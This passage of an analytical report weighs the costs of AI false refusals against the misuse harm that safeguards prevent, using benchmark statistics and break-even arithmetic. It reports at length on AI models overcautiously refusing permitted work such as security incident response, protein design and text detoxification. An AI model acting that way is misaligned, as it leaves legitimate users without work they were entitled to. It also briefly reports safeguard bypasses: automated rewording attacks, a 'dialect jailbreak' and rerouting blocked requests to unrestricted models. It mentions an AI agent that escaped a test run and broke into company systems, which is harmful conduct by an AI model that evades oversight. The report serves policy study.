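If q is 0.25% and a session has 20 requests, the chance of at least one refusal is 4.9%. For a user with 20 such sessions a month, n is 400 and the chance rises to 63%. A provider could describe the same safeguard as affecting 0.25% of requests, about 5% of sessions, or nearly two-thirds of regular users each month.

Blocks are probably not independent. A programmer testing an exploit may trigger the classifier repeatedly in one afternoon, while someone planning a holiday never does. In 1,000 sessions of 20 requests each, a 0.25% block rate produces 50 blocks, which would affect about 49 sessions if they were independent but only 10 if they came in groups of five. The block rate is the same in both cases, but when blocks cluster, a few people lose much more of their work.

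Repeating a refused request doesn't reliably get an answer. When a model refused a prompt that wasn't harmful, Jordan sent it the same prompt four more times. By the main scoring rule, only 2% to 15% of these prompts drew a mixture of answers and refusals, depending on the model. More permissive rules gave shares between 22% and 35%, because the judges often disagreed about borderline replies. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, found that false refusals were especially common in complex conversations with several turns. Single-prompt benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench may therefore understate the problem for people doing long, connected tasks.

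Clustering also makes it hard to infer the share of requests blocked from the share of sessions affected. Anthropic gave 5% of sessions as an upper limit at Fable 5's launch. If the safeguards triggered in that many sessions, and each session had 20 requests, they triggered on anywhere from 0.25% of requests (one per affected session) to 5% (every request in those sessions).

Counting wrongly flagged prompts can also miss most of the people who lose access. If an organization hasn't attached identifiers to its users' traffic, OpenAI may suspend everyone there from certain models. If one employee out of 500 triggers such a suspension, the other 499 lose access without having sent a suspicious request.

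### How much of this is due to attackers

Measuring the attacker-caused cost L(a) − L(0) would require comparing the same system with more and fewer attackers, which none of these studies does. Cui and colleagues' experiment with added system prompts comes closer than their correlation because it changed only the safeguard. But the researchers chose the prompts, so the experiment can't show how a provider responds to an attack. A provider made the change with Opus 4.7, but Weidener and colleagues have no evidence that an attack prompted it, and the model changed at the same time as any filter.

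Jordan's counts for Opus 5 put a rough upper limit of about 62% on the share of these false refusals that attackers could account for. Under the earlier definition, if all attackers disappeared, the model would keep its training but the provider could switch off its classifiers. The 517 benign prompts that the classifier blocked might then get an answer, while the model would still refuse the 320 or so that it refused itself. The true share is lower if the model would also have refused some of the blocked prompts, and lower still if one excludes blocks that a better classifier would have avoided.

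That limit applies to one model on one set of difficult prompts, and the limits for other models would be very different. GPT-5 mini refused more than a third of the FalseReject prompts, but its limit would be zero because it had no classifier blocks in Jordan's test. Its refusals came from training, which the definition holds fixed.

A provider could measure the effect of a particular attack much more directly. It could take the classifiers it used before and after responding to the attack, run both on the same sample of legitimate requests with the same underlying model, and publish the difference in refusal rates. In June 2026, Anthropic had both versions of Fable 5's classifier and the traffic to test them on.

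## Which legitimate users bear the cost

A provider that wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests could be refusing half of what some of its users ask. Suppose that 2% of users work in a sensitive field and draw every false refusal, and that everyone uses the model equally. Out of 10,000 legitimate requests, these users send 200 and get all 100 refusals. Everybody else gets none. For any group,

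group's refusal rate = average rate × (its share of false refusals / its share of legitimate requests)

A policy might wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate requests, all of them from the 2% of legitimate users who work in a sensitive field. If everyone uses the model equally, those users have half of their requests refused (1% / 2% = 50%). If they used the model twice as much as others, they would send nearly 4% of the requests and have about a quarter of them refused.

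Safeguards can affect some legitimate users far more than others. Fable 5 at launch blocked almost all biology queries, so a biologist who used it only for work would have got the weaker fallback nearly every time, even though the average fallback rate across all users was low.

### Security professionals

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI providers' safeguards hindered the company while it was responding to a break-in. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, found in July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its internal systems. Its staff first tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events using leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model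 whose weights anyone can download, on the company's own machines.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, objected to tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged" during an incident, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). Delangue's business depends on open models, and he had already opposed restrictions on them. The company was milder in its own disclosure, and wrote that the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence Security, stressed that the attacking agent had no restrictions while the defenders' tools refused to help. All three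 men were discussing the same incident, so their agreement adds little evidence about how often such refusals happen.

It is also hard to tell how much the block hindered the response. In Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco writes that switching models delayed it. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay, and reports that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Using its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to an outside company. Bianco adds that the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test run without its safeguards. The case therefore shows how a refusal can affect defenders, but is little evidence of which models criminals choose.

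A more ordinary complaint appears in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a senior product engineer. The engineer asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product the engineer controlled. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. At other times the engineer wanted to know whether published exploit code would work against the product, and got an older model that also resisted. If the account is accurate, the first block was either an error or part of the safety margin by Anthropic's own categories. Adapting exploit code is closer to what the company blocks on purpose.

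None of these accounts is enough to calculate a refusal rate. Campbell and colleagues measured refusal rates on real defensive prompts, but only for models from 2024.

### Biologists and clinicians

Models can refuse biology and medical requests at very different rates, even though the two fields overlap. Six of the 19 models in RefusalBench refused about a third or more of benign protein-design requests.

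Medical questions fared much better in *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark that 23 physicians and medical experts helped build. It collected 400 answers to open-ended questions in English from each of GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. None of the models explicitly declined any question. *HealMed* counted a refusal only when a model declined and gave no substantive information, so it did not count vague or evasive answers.

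One of the three collections behind these questions covers biology, which suggests that the four models readily answer ordinary biology questions too. Refusals probably fall mostly on people who design proteins or work with dangerous organisms, rather than on everyone in the life sciences. That may not hold for a model like Fable 5 at launch, and none of the four models was from Anthropic. A clinician asking about a common treatment probably loses little, while one studying how a toxin works may face the same refusals as protein designers. None of these tests followed people at work, so they didn't measure how much research or care the refusals delayed.

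### People who handle abusive text

Content moderators and researchers have to work with hateful text to reduce it. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on one such task, using the instruction "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning." The models were mostly small or old, and included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. Any refusal of this task is a false refusal, no matter how vile the text is, because the user is asking for a less abusive version.

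The researchers took the English texts from three public collections and removed the neutral examples. Refusal rates ran from 2.7% to 16.9% on Davidson, which had about 20,000 texts, and from 3.7% to 20.1% on ParaDetox, which had about 15,000. Rates were highest on HateXplain, which had about 12,000. Mixtral refused 32.5% of those texts but had the lowest rate of the nine models on ParaDetox, so a moderator couldn't pick the most helpful model from one collection alone. Im and colleagues suspect that HateXplain draws more refusals because it names social groups more often.

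These rates include answers that added moral advice to the rewritten text, so some users counted as refused got what they needed. Another model, Phi-4, labeled the answers, and its labels matched one human annotator's on 83.5% of a sample of 200.

To compare the targets of the abuse, Im and colleagues divided each category's share of the false refusals by its share of the texts, the same ratio as in the formula above. Across models and collections, the ratio averaged 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. At these ratios, a model that refused 10% of texts overall would refuse about 16% of those with abuse about nationality and 8% of those with abuse about gender. Some of the difference between categories may reflect the severity of the abuse, because models tended to refuse the more toxic texts and the ratios don't adjust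 for toxicity.

The categories describe the targets of abuse, who are often not the users. A moderator who deals mainly with abuse about nationality would have more requests refused, regardless of the moderator's nationality. *VISTA* (2026) found a similar effect with pictures. Qwen2-VL, an older model, refused 51% of requests about Asian people and 35% of those about Black people, while four of the six models tested refused at most 2.2%.

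Attackers probably account for little of this, because seven of the nine models in the hate-speech study are open-weight. Refusals in such models normally come from their training, which the definition of attacker-caused cost holds fixed.

### Speakers of other languages

Im and colleagues also gave five of the models hateful texts in French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. The models refused Spanish texts most often and Chinese texts least often. Gemma 2 9B refused over 40% of the Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini had the lowest refusal rate for Chinese, at 0.44%. Each language had its own collection of texts, so the differences may come from the texts rather than the language.

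A second experiment tested the same texts in English and Chinese. When GPT-4o mini worked on HateXplain in English, 11.8% of its answers counted as refusals. That share fell to 1.1% when the researchers translated the texts into Chinese, had the model rewrite them, and translated the results back. Translation may have softened some of the abuse, but a tenfold drop suggests that language also affects refusals. Im and colleagues suspect that the models are worse at recognizing harm in Chinese, not better at recognizing harmless requests. If so, attackers can also get fewer refusals by translating their requests into Chinese.

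Language affects refusals much less when the questions are medical. *HealMed* tested four models in nine languages, with 3,600 answers from each model. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 16 times. Fourteen of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, where its refusal rates were still only 1.5% and 2%. GPT-5.4 refused twice, o4-mini once and Gemini 3 Flash never, and none of these refusals was in Swahili or Zulu.

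Swahili and Zulu speakers get poor answers far more often than English speakers. Across ten models, the share of answers scoring below 3 out of 5 was 10% in English, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu, though it stayed steady across languages for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Attackers didn't cause this loss in quality, and counting refusals would miss nearly all of it.

### Stated identity, dialect and occupation

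Researchers can test for unequal treatment more directly by keeping the request the same and changing who the user claims to be. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) recounts an early study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The models withheld information more often when a short biography suggested that the user had weak English, had little education or lived outside the US. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't describe current models.

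Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 16 open-weight models with 15 personas, three tasks and nine prompt wordings. They sampled combinations at random because there were too many to test. The models adopted the personas themselves, so the experiment only indirectly tests how models treat users. Average refusal rates ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied persona to 14.7% for a Black persona, and the rate for a white persona was 12.3%.

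The choice of model mattered far more than the persona. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Personas generally made less difference in newer models, although Google's Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas.

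Haq and Saldías tested both stated identity and dialect. They asked two small open-weight models for short completions of 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion or politics. In some versions the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man, always a sales executive. In others the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in standard American English, African American Vernacular English or Singapore English. One model, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused. With the other, Gemma 3 12B, claiming to be Black raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with claiming to be white. Claiming to be Singaporean lowered it by 1.8 points.

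Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and could have come from confusion about an unfinished sentence as much as from caution. The table shows the number of evasions for each version.

| How the instruction presented the user | Evasions in about 2,200 answers |
|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 630 |
| Stated white or Singaporean identity (average of the two) | 424 |
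| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| African American Vernacular English | 116 |
| Singapore English | 16 |

Standard English with no stated identity drew slightly fewer evasions than African American Vernacular English did. The low evasion numbers for dialect, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak", therefore seem to come mostly from leaving out the identity statement. Only Singapore English had a clear advantage of its own. By the same comparison, stating any identity made evasions several times as common, and stating a Black identity increased them further.

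Refusal rates varied more for joke requests. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), presenting the speaker as blind or as a janitor reduced refusals by 15 to 16 percentage points. Claude's refusals rose by 20 points when a straight speaker joked about bisexual people. Some of these differences may be defensible, since the meaning of a joke about a group can depend on who tells it.

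A janitor's job is unrelated to dangerous knowledge, but the protein-design and cyber-defense experiments described earlier tested roles that were related to it. In those experiments, claiming a relevant role sometimes made refusals more likely.

### Why automated work suffers more

A refusal can do much more harm to an automated workflow than to a person asking separate questions. Suppose again that each request has an independent 0.25% chance of being falsely refused. A person who asks 200 unrelated questions loses half an answer on average. An agent whose task takes 200 requests, and fails if any one is refused, finishes only 61% of its tasks, which is equivalent to losing 79 of every 200 answers. An agent that can save its progress or pass the blocked step to another model loses much less.

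Automated systems also tend to send material as they find it. An analyst might describe a suspicious log entry in general terms before asking a model about it, whereas Hugging Face's agents had to process the attacker's actual commands. The hate-speech study involved the same problem, because a harmless instruction came with harmful text.

Cisco Talos suggests that security teams install software that detects refusals and reroutes the blocked requests to a smaller, unrestricted model under the team's control. This keeps the task going, but the team has to maintain two models, which may interpret the same prompt differently.

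### How attackers and legitimate users respond to a block

A user whose request is blocked can repeat it, reword it, switch to another model or give up. Evidence about which users do what is mostly anecdotal, but attackers have some clear advantages.

Repeating a request unchanged rarely helped in Jordan's tests, and rewording favors the most persistent users. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries three has about a 3% chance of an answer. Someone who tries 400, the number Anthropic allowed the automated attacker in its test of Fable 5.1, has about a 98% chance. Few people with a bug to fix will try 400 wordings. They may also have more to lose, because repeated flagged requests can lead to limits on an account their whole company depends on.

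How easily a user can switch models depends more on skill and equipment than on motive. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open models is its business. Bianco notes that other organizations may wait months for the hardware and lack the specialists to run it, though they can also rent capacity from companies that add no refusals of their own. He argues that attackers, by contrast, face no penalty, and that state-backed groups moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them. Lawfare qualifies this, saying that open-weight models speed up expert attackers but can't run a fully automated campaign on request. A novice attacker may therefore find switching about as hard as a small firm's only IT worker does.

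Bianco also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, defenders who can switch to one lose little ability. Attackers who switch face the same gap, whatever its size, so it can't explain much of the asymmetry between the two groups. Timing probably explains more, because an attacker can set up an unrestricted model before starting, while a defender may discover the block during an emergency. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

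Users who give up are the hardest to count. A provider can record each block, but it can't tell from its logs whether the user found the answer elsewhere or left a flaw unrepaired. Cisco Talos advises security teams to track how often models refuse them. Teams that also recorded what their staff did after each refusal could begin to measure this loss.

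## Weighing the losses of legitimate users against the harm prevented

The threshold rule can justify a refusal policy even if nearly all the requests it blocks are legitimate, but nobody has measured most of the amounts involved. A rough estimate can still show about how much harm the policy would have to prevent and which unknowns could change the answer.

### The account

Safeguards affect four groups.

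| Group | Gains from the safeguards | Added or remaining losses |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users | Protection from misuse, and sometimes earlier access to a strong model | Lost answers, time and privacy |
| Attackers | None | Lost proceeds, and the effort of getting past the safeguards |
| Victims of misuse | The harm prevented | The harm still missed, and harm that refused defenders could have stopped |
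| Provider | Fewer scandals and penalties | Computing, staff time and lost customers |

Most people would give the attackers' losses no weight. Leaving those out, the safeguards are worth having if

u × M > N × L + C

Here M is the yearly harm that people would do with the model's help if the safeguards didn't block their requests, and u is the share of that harm they couldn't do by other means. N is the yearly number of false refusals, L is the average loss from one, and C is what the provider spends on the safeguards. The inequality leaves out the harm from requests the safeguards miss, because that harm happens with or without them. It does matter when comparing two safeguards, since the one that misses less harm has a larger M.

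Some losses are easy to count twice. If a refused user moves to a competitor, the provider's lost subscription is mostly the competitor's gain, so adding all of it to the user's loss would overstate the total loss. Fines can be double-counted in a similar way. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models how much competing firms spend on safety, counts only the consumer harm that fines don't cover.

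L should also include losses to people who didn't send the request, which are easy to miss. For example, if the shop programmer can't test the repair and an intruder later gets in, the shop's customers suffer too.

Sending blocked requests to a fallback model instead of refusing them reduces both the losses of legitimate users and the harm prevented. By August 2026, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which Anthropic says can't help a malicious user as much. Legitimate users and attackers then both lose only the difference between the two models' answers.

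### What attackers can get elsewhere

The value of u varies greatly by task. It may be close to 0 for finding ordinary software flaws, since the freely downloadable Kimi K2.7 could find the ones in Amazon's report. It is much higher for the most dangerous work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of Kimi K3, K2.7's successor, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The most capable models, tested with their safeguards off, produced one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

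The institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. Refusing to write a browser exploit therefore denies attackers help they can't get from K3, but they can mostly still get K3 to search for simple flaws if another model refuses.

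This advantage is temporary. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months. If these gaps persist, blocking a particular task delays attackers by perhaps half a year. That delay could still help if defenders use it to fix what attackers would have exploited.

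Some people can use a substitute more easily than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for a lab deciding whether to release a model's weights, and much of the reasoning also applies to blocking a task on a hosted model. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

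In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits for a substitute are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey assumed these values rather than measuring them. At these rates, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute after one year, so the restriction would be holding back a larger share of defenders than of the attackers it was meant for.

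The restriction may still be justified, because Commey also includes opportunistic attackers, who will misuse a model if it is easy but won't try hard to find another. Their λ is close to 0, so the restriction stops nearly all of them. The value of a refusal therefore depends heavily on how much harm unskilled people could do with the answer.

Open-weight models may not help such people as much as the models' abilities suggest. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that misuse of the largest ones will be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and adapting them takes expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. But some models have few safeguards to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*,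 the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

Anthropic's case for blocking so much in biology depends on a high u. The company says its own assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable anywhere else. Outsiders can test claims like this with uplift trials, in which novices attempt part of a dangerous task with a model's help. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts graded them. The results met or approached the study's thresholds for material uplift, most notably for radiological attacks. But a good plan is still far from a working weapon, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*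 (2026) notes that trials involving hands-on laboratory work are rare and mostly very small.

The choice of comparison group also matters. If the other participants have no AI, a trial measures what AI adds, but not what the model being tested adds. The developer Reflection made the more useful comparison in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), testing whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, but this kind of comparison comes closest to measuring u.

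### A break-even example

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that a provider's safeguards cause 100,000 false refusals a day, and that each costs the user $0.50 on average, which is 72 seconds of time at $25 an hour. Over a year, this comes to about $18 million. If the safeguards make a $100 billion catastrophe less likely, they are worth that cost as long as they reduce its yearly chance by more than about 1 in 5,500. (This ignores the cost of running them. Another $20 million a year for that would raise the required reduction to about 1 in 2,600.)

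Nobody could detect such a small change from the record of past disasters, so a provider has to rely on judgments about what attackers want, what they can do, and how much the model would help them.

For smaller harms, the safeguards have to prevent actual events regularly.

| Harm per event | Needed each year if a false refusal costs $0.50 | Needed each year if it costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | A 1 in 5,500 lower chance | A 1 in 550 lower chance |
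| $10 million | About 2 fewer events | About 18 fewer events |
| $500 | 36,500 fewer events | 365,000 fewer events |

The last row might represent a common type of fraud. If each false refusal costs $0.50, the safeguards would have to prevent 100 frauds a day to break even. If nine in ten of the fraudsters they stop can succeed with another tool, the safeguards would have to stop 1,000 a day. The same number of false refusals can therefore be worth accepting to prevent an epidemic but not to prevent petty fraud.

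The average of $0.50 could easily be wrong. If one false refusal in a hundred costs somebody $100 of work and the rest cost $0.50 each, the average is about $1.50. The yearly cost then triples to about $55 million, and the required reduction in the chance of catastrophe rises to about 1 in 1,800.

Safeguards can be better than nothing and still be too strict. Suppose that without safeguards the catastrophe has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of $200 million. Assume also that attackers have no substitutes and that the chance falls in proportion to the malicious requests caught. With the normal curves used earlier and d = 3, a threshold that blocks 1.2% of legitimate requests catches 77% of malicious ones. This prevents $154 million of expected harm, and we assume the false refusals cost $18 million. A stricter threshold that blocks 6.7% of legitimate requests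 catches 93% of malicious ones, preventing $187 million of expected harm at a cost of $104 million. The stricter threshold is still better than no safeguards, but it costs $86 million more than the first and prevents only another $33 million of harm.

Low uplift changes the result again. If attackers could do nine-tenths of the harm with other tools, even the looser threshold would prevent only about $15 million in harm, less than the $18 million it costs.

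Strict policies can also cause large losses without preventing any harm. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulated AI agents interacting under different rules. The strict rules reduced total welfare by over 40% without making the interactions any less toxic. Simulated agents are weak evidence about real chatbot users, but Claude Opus 4.7 followed the same pattern on the protein-design prompts described earlier, where it refused more benign requests than its predecessor and caught no more dual-use ones.

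### The comparison with email spam

Spam is a rare case in which economists have estimated in dollars both what offenders gain and what they cost everyone else. Reiley and Rao put the cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertise took in about $200 million worldwide, which gives the ratio of about 100 to 1 mentioned earlier.

The revenue figure draws on the work of computer scientists who infiltrated and monitored spammers' operations. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), an economist's commentary on the study, explains the costs. About $14 billion is the value of the time people spend on spam that gets past their filters, at 5 seconds per message and $25 an hour. That is 3.5 cents per message, which implies about 400 billion messages a year. Another $6.5 billion is a rough guess at the cost of anti-spam technology.

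Small assumptions make a big difference to such a total. The commentator asked other people and concluded that dealing with a spam message takes closer to one second. The time cost then falls to $2.8 billion, and the ratio to a little under 50 to 1.

The ratio doesn't apply directly to AI refusals. In the terms used above, the $14 billion corresponds to harm the safeguards miss, and the $6.5 billion to the cost of running them. Neither amount includes the loss when a filter hides a message somebody wanted, which is the closest equivalent to a false refusal.

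To estimate a ratio for refusals, researchers would need three measurements. The first is the number of false refusals that attackers cause, which a provider could estimate with the before-and-after test of its classifiers described earlier. The second is the loss from each false refusal, which researchers could estimate by following what a sample of refused users did next. The third is how much attackers gain from the model. This is harder to find out than a spammer's revenue, because a ransomware gang would earn much of its money without the model, and some attackers want destruction rather than money.

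Even a good estimate of the ratio of legitimate users' losses to attackers' gains would be easy to misread. Suppose that false refusals cost $18 million a year while attackers earn $1 million with the model's help, a ratio of 18 to 1. If the provider then improves its safeguards so that attackers earn only $100,000, with no more false refusals than before, the ratio rises to 180 to 1 even though everyone except the attackers is better off. A high ratio means that attackers gain little compared with what they cost others, but whether the provider should block less depends on the harm prevented.

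In the spam study, Reiley and Rao calculated that without anti-spam technology people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion, but they warned against taking the number literally. As Digitopoly points out, people would give up email long before losing that much. Similarly, if AI misuse became rampant, companies and hospitals would strengthen their own defenses, so an estimate of M that assumes everyone else carries on as before will be too high.

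### Is it really an external cost?

Digitopoly doubts that spam is best described as an "externality", and suggests that having to fight it comes with an open system in which strangers can write to each other. One could likewise say that false refusals come with offering a powerful model to anyone who signs up. But openness leads to these losses because of attackers, so this description is compatible with saying that attackers cause them, and the objection is less serious than others.

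The provider decides what to block, but attackers can also cause legitimate users' losses. The threshold rule gives a way to separate the two causes. If the best threshold would block 6.7% of legitimate requests, but the provider overestimates the harm and blocks 23%, the additional 16.3 percentage points come from the provider's mistake. Attackers are responsible for the 6.7%, since a provider that made no mistake would still block that much.

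In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Coase (1960) raised a deeper objection to blaming one side. In one example, the noise and vibration from a confectioner's machinery disturb a doctor's work. Stopping the machinery would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner, so Coase described the problem as "of a reciprocal nature", and the question is which harm is more serious.

Refusals have this reciprocal structure too. If no legitimate user ever asked for an exploit, a provider could block every such request at no cost to anyone honest. Legitimate demand gives attackers cover. In a million requests with 100 malicious ones and d = 3, the best threshold causes false refusals worth about 66,800L. It also lets through 6.7 malicious requests, which do about the same amount of harm. The attackers' presence costs legitimate users the first amount, and the legitimate users' presence costs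 the victims the second. (The amounts match only because both error rates are 6.7% in this example.)

Coase's argument is right about causes, but it doesn't make everyone's claims equal. An attacker has no claim to an answer that would help with a crime. The difficult conflict is between legitimate users and potential victims, neither of whom has done anything wrong. They can't settle it by bargaining, because future victims don't know they will be victims. Somebody else has to compare the harm to each group, and at present the provider usually does.

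Legitimate users are also potential victims, so the protection they receive offsets some of their loss. In the break-even example, the looser threshold prevents $154 million of expected harm and costs users $18 million. If those users would have suffered a tenth of the harm, the protection is worth about $15 million to them, slightly less than they lose. At a fifth, it is worth about $31 million, and they benefit overall. This protection is a good reason to accept the safeguards, but the attackers are still responsible for the users' losses, since without attackers there would be neither the refusals nor the danger.

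### Who pays and who benefits

Some legitimate users also benefit from restrictions that hurt others. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5 because, it says, waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. Programmers and writers got the model sooner, while biologists bore most of the burden.

In August, Anthropic released a better classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate users' total losses must have fallen a great deal, but the people who had lost the most saw little improvement.

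Part of the difficulty is estimating the total loss correctly. If 100,000 people lose $0.50 each, the total is $50,000, the same as if 500 people lose $100 each. A provider that estimates the average loss from ordinary users will miss most of the $100 losses, an error that better measurement would fix.

Even a correct total of the losses doesn't show who bears them, and there are reasons to give concentrated losses extra weight. The same specialists are refused again and again, they get no compensation, and many can't avoid the refusals without changing what they work on. But victims of misuse may lose their savings or their lives, so any extra weight for concentrated losses has to apply to their losses too, and this will often favor stricter safeguards.

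Moderate weights make little difference when the possible harm is enormous. If specialists bear half of the $18 million loss and their losses count triple, the weighted cost doubles to about $36 million. The safeguards then have to reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by about 1 in 2,700 instead of 1 in 5,500. For the $500 frauds, they would have to prevent 200 a day instead of 100, which could well determine whether the block is worthwhile.

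### Do providers block too much or too little?

A provider weighs its own losses, which may be very different from the total losses. Suppose it bears a share h of the harm from misuse, through lawsuits, penalties and damage to its reputation, and a share r of the loss from false refusals, mainly through customers who leave. The provider's best threshold is then calculated with K × r/h instead of K. If the two shares are equal, even if both are small, the provider chooses the right threshold. It blocks too much if h is larger than r and too little if h is smaller.

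For example, take d = 3 and 1 malicious request in 10,000 again, with r = 20%. A provider that bears only 2% of the harm will block 1.2% of legitimate requests, instead of the optimal 6.7%. If a political backlash costs it twice as much as the harm itself (h = 200%), it will block 23%.

The value of h is probably small, because the victims of AI misuse are often not the provider's customers. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a related case, in which a company deploys an AI agent that hackers may take over. If outsiders lose e times as much as the company in a breach, the total loss is 1 + e times the company's own. When e is 9, a company that considers only its own loss ignores nine-tenths of the total.

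Lawsuits can correct this only up to a point. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), on AI tools that give legal help, describes what economists call the judgment-proof problem: a company has no reason to worry about damage beyond what it can pay for. A small developer that could cause a $100 billion catastrophe is in that position. According to the same paper, relying purely on liability can also make companies too cautious, particularly when a technology's risks are very uncertain.

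Customers, meanwhile, react to refusals immediately. The same language model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness in public chat logs as something like an experiment, comparing how often users sent another message after each outcome. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, seven showed significant drops after a refusal, of about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

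The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023, so these numbers may not apply to current products. They also include people whose requests the model was right to refuse, and a provider may want some of those people to leave. Users who stay are not necessarily satisfied. For one model, refused users seemed somewhat more likely to continue, though the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev attributes this to users who kept retrying. The study measured whether people left a conversation, not whether they canceled a subscription.

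People may prefer a wrong answer to none. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the AI had made up. Explaining infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Even so, a provider that tuned its model to satisfaction scores would have a reason to refuse less.

Serious misuse is more visible than most false refusals. It has victims, news coverage and sometimes an official who can restrict the model, as Anthropic learned in June. Most false refusals leave only an entry in a log. A manager setting the threshold can therefore expect much more trouble from one serious missed case than from thousands of unnecessary blocks.

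Providers have a reason to fix a false refusal quickly when it becomes public. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and was switched to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer. A specialist whose refused request is confidential, or too technical to make a good story, can't count on the same attention.

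Evidence from 2026 suggests that providers err in different directions. Anthropic probably blocked too much cybersecurity work in June, if its own tests of the bypass were right. Its biology policy is harder to judge. The August classifier removed most fallbacks while still generally blocking harmful requests and dual-use research, so most of the earlier fallbacks had probably prevented little harm. But Anthropic didn't have that classifier in June, and if it was right about the uplift, a crude block may have been the best option available.

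Some open-weight developers probably block too little. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed exploit development and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did. The Next Web reported that SaferAI, by contrast, couldn't finish its cybersecurity test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model consistently refused.

Once people can download a model that performs a dangerous task, refusing that task prevents less harm at every other provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A legitimate user who is refused and can't easily switch still loses almost as much as before. The developer of the downloadable model has little reason to consider this loss, because the refused users are other providers' customers.

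## Whether tiered access and identity verification lower the cost or move it

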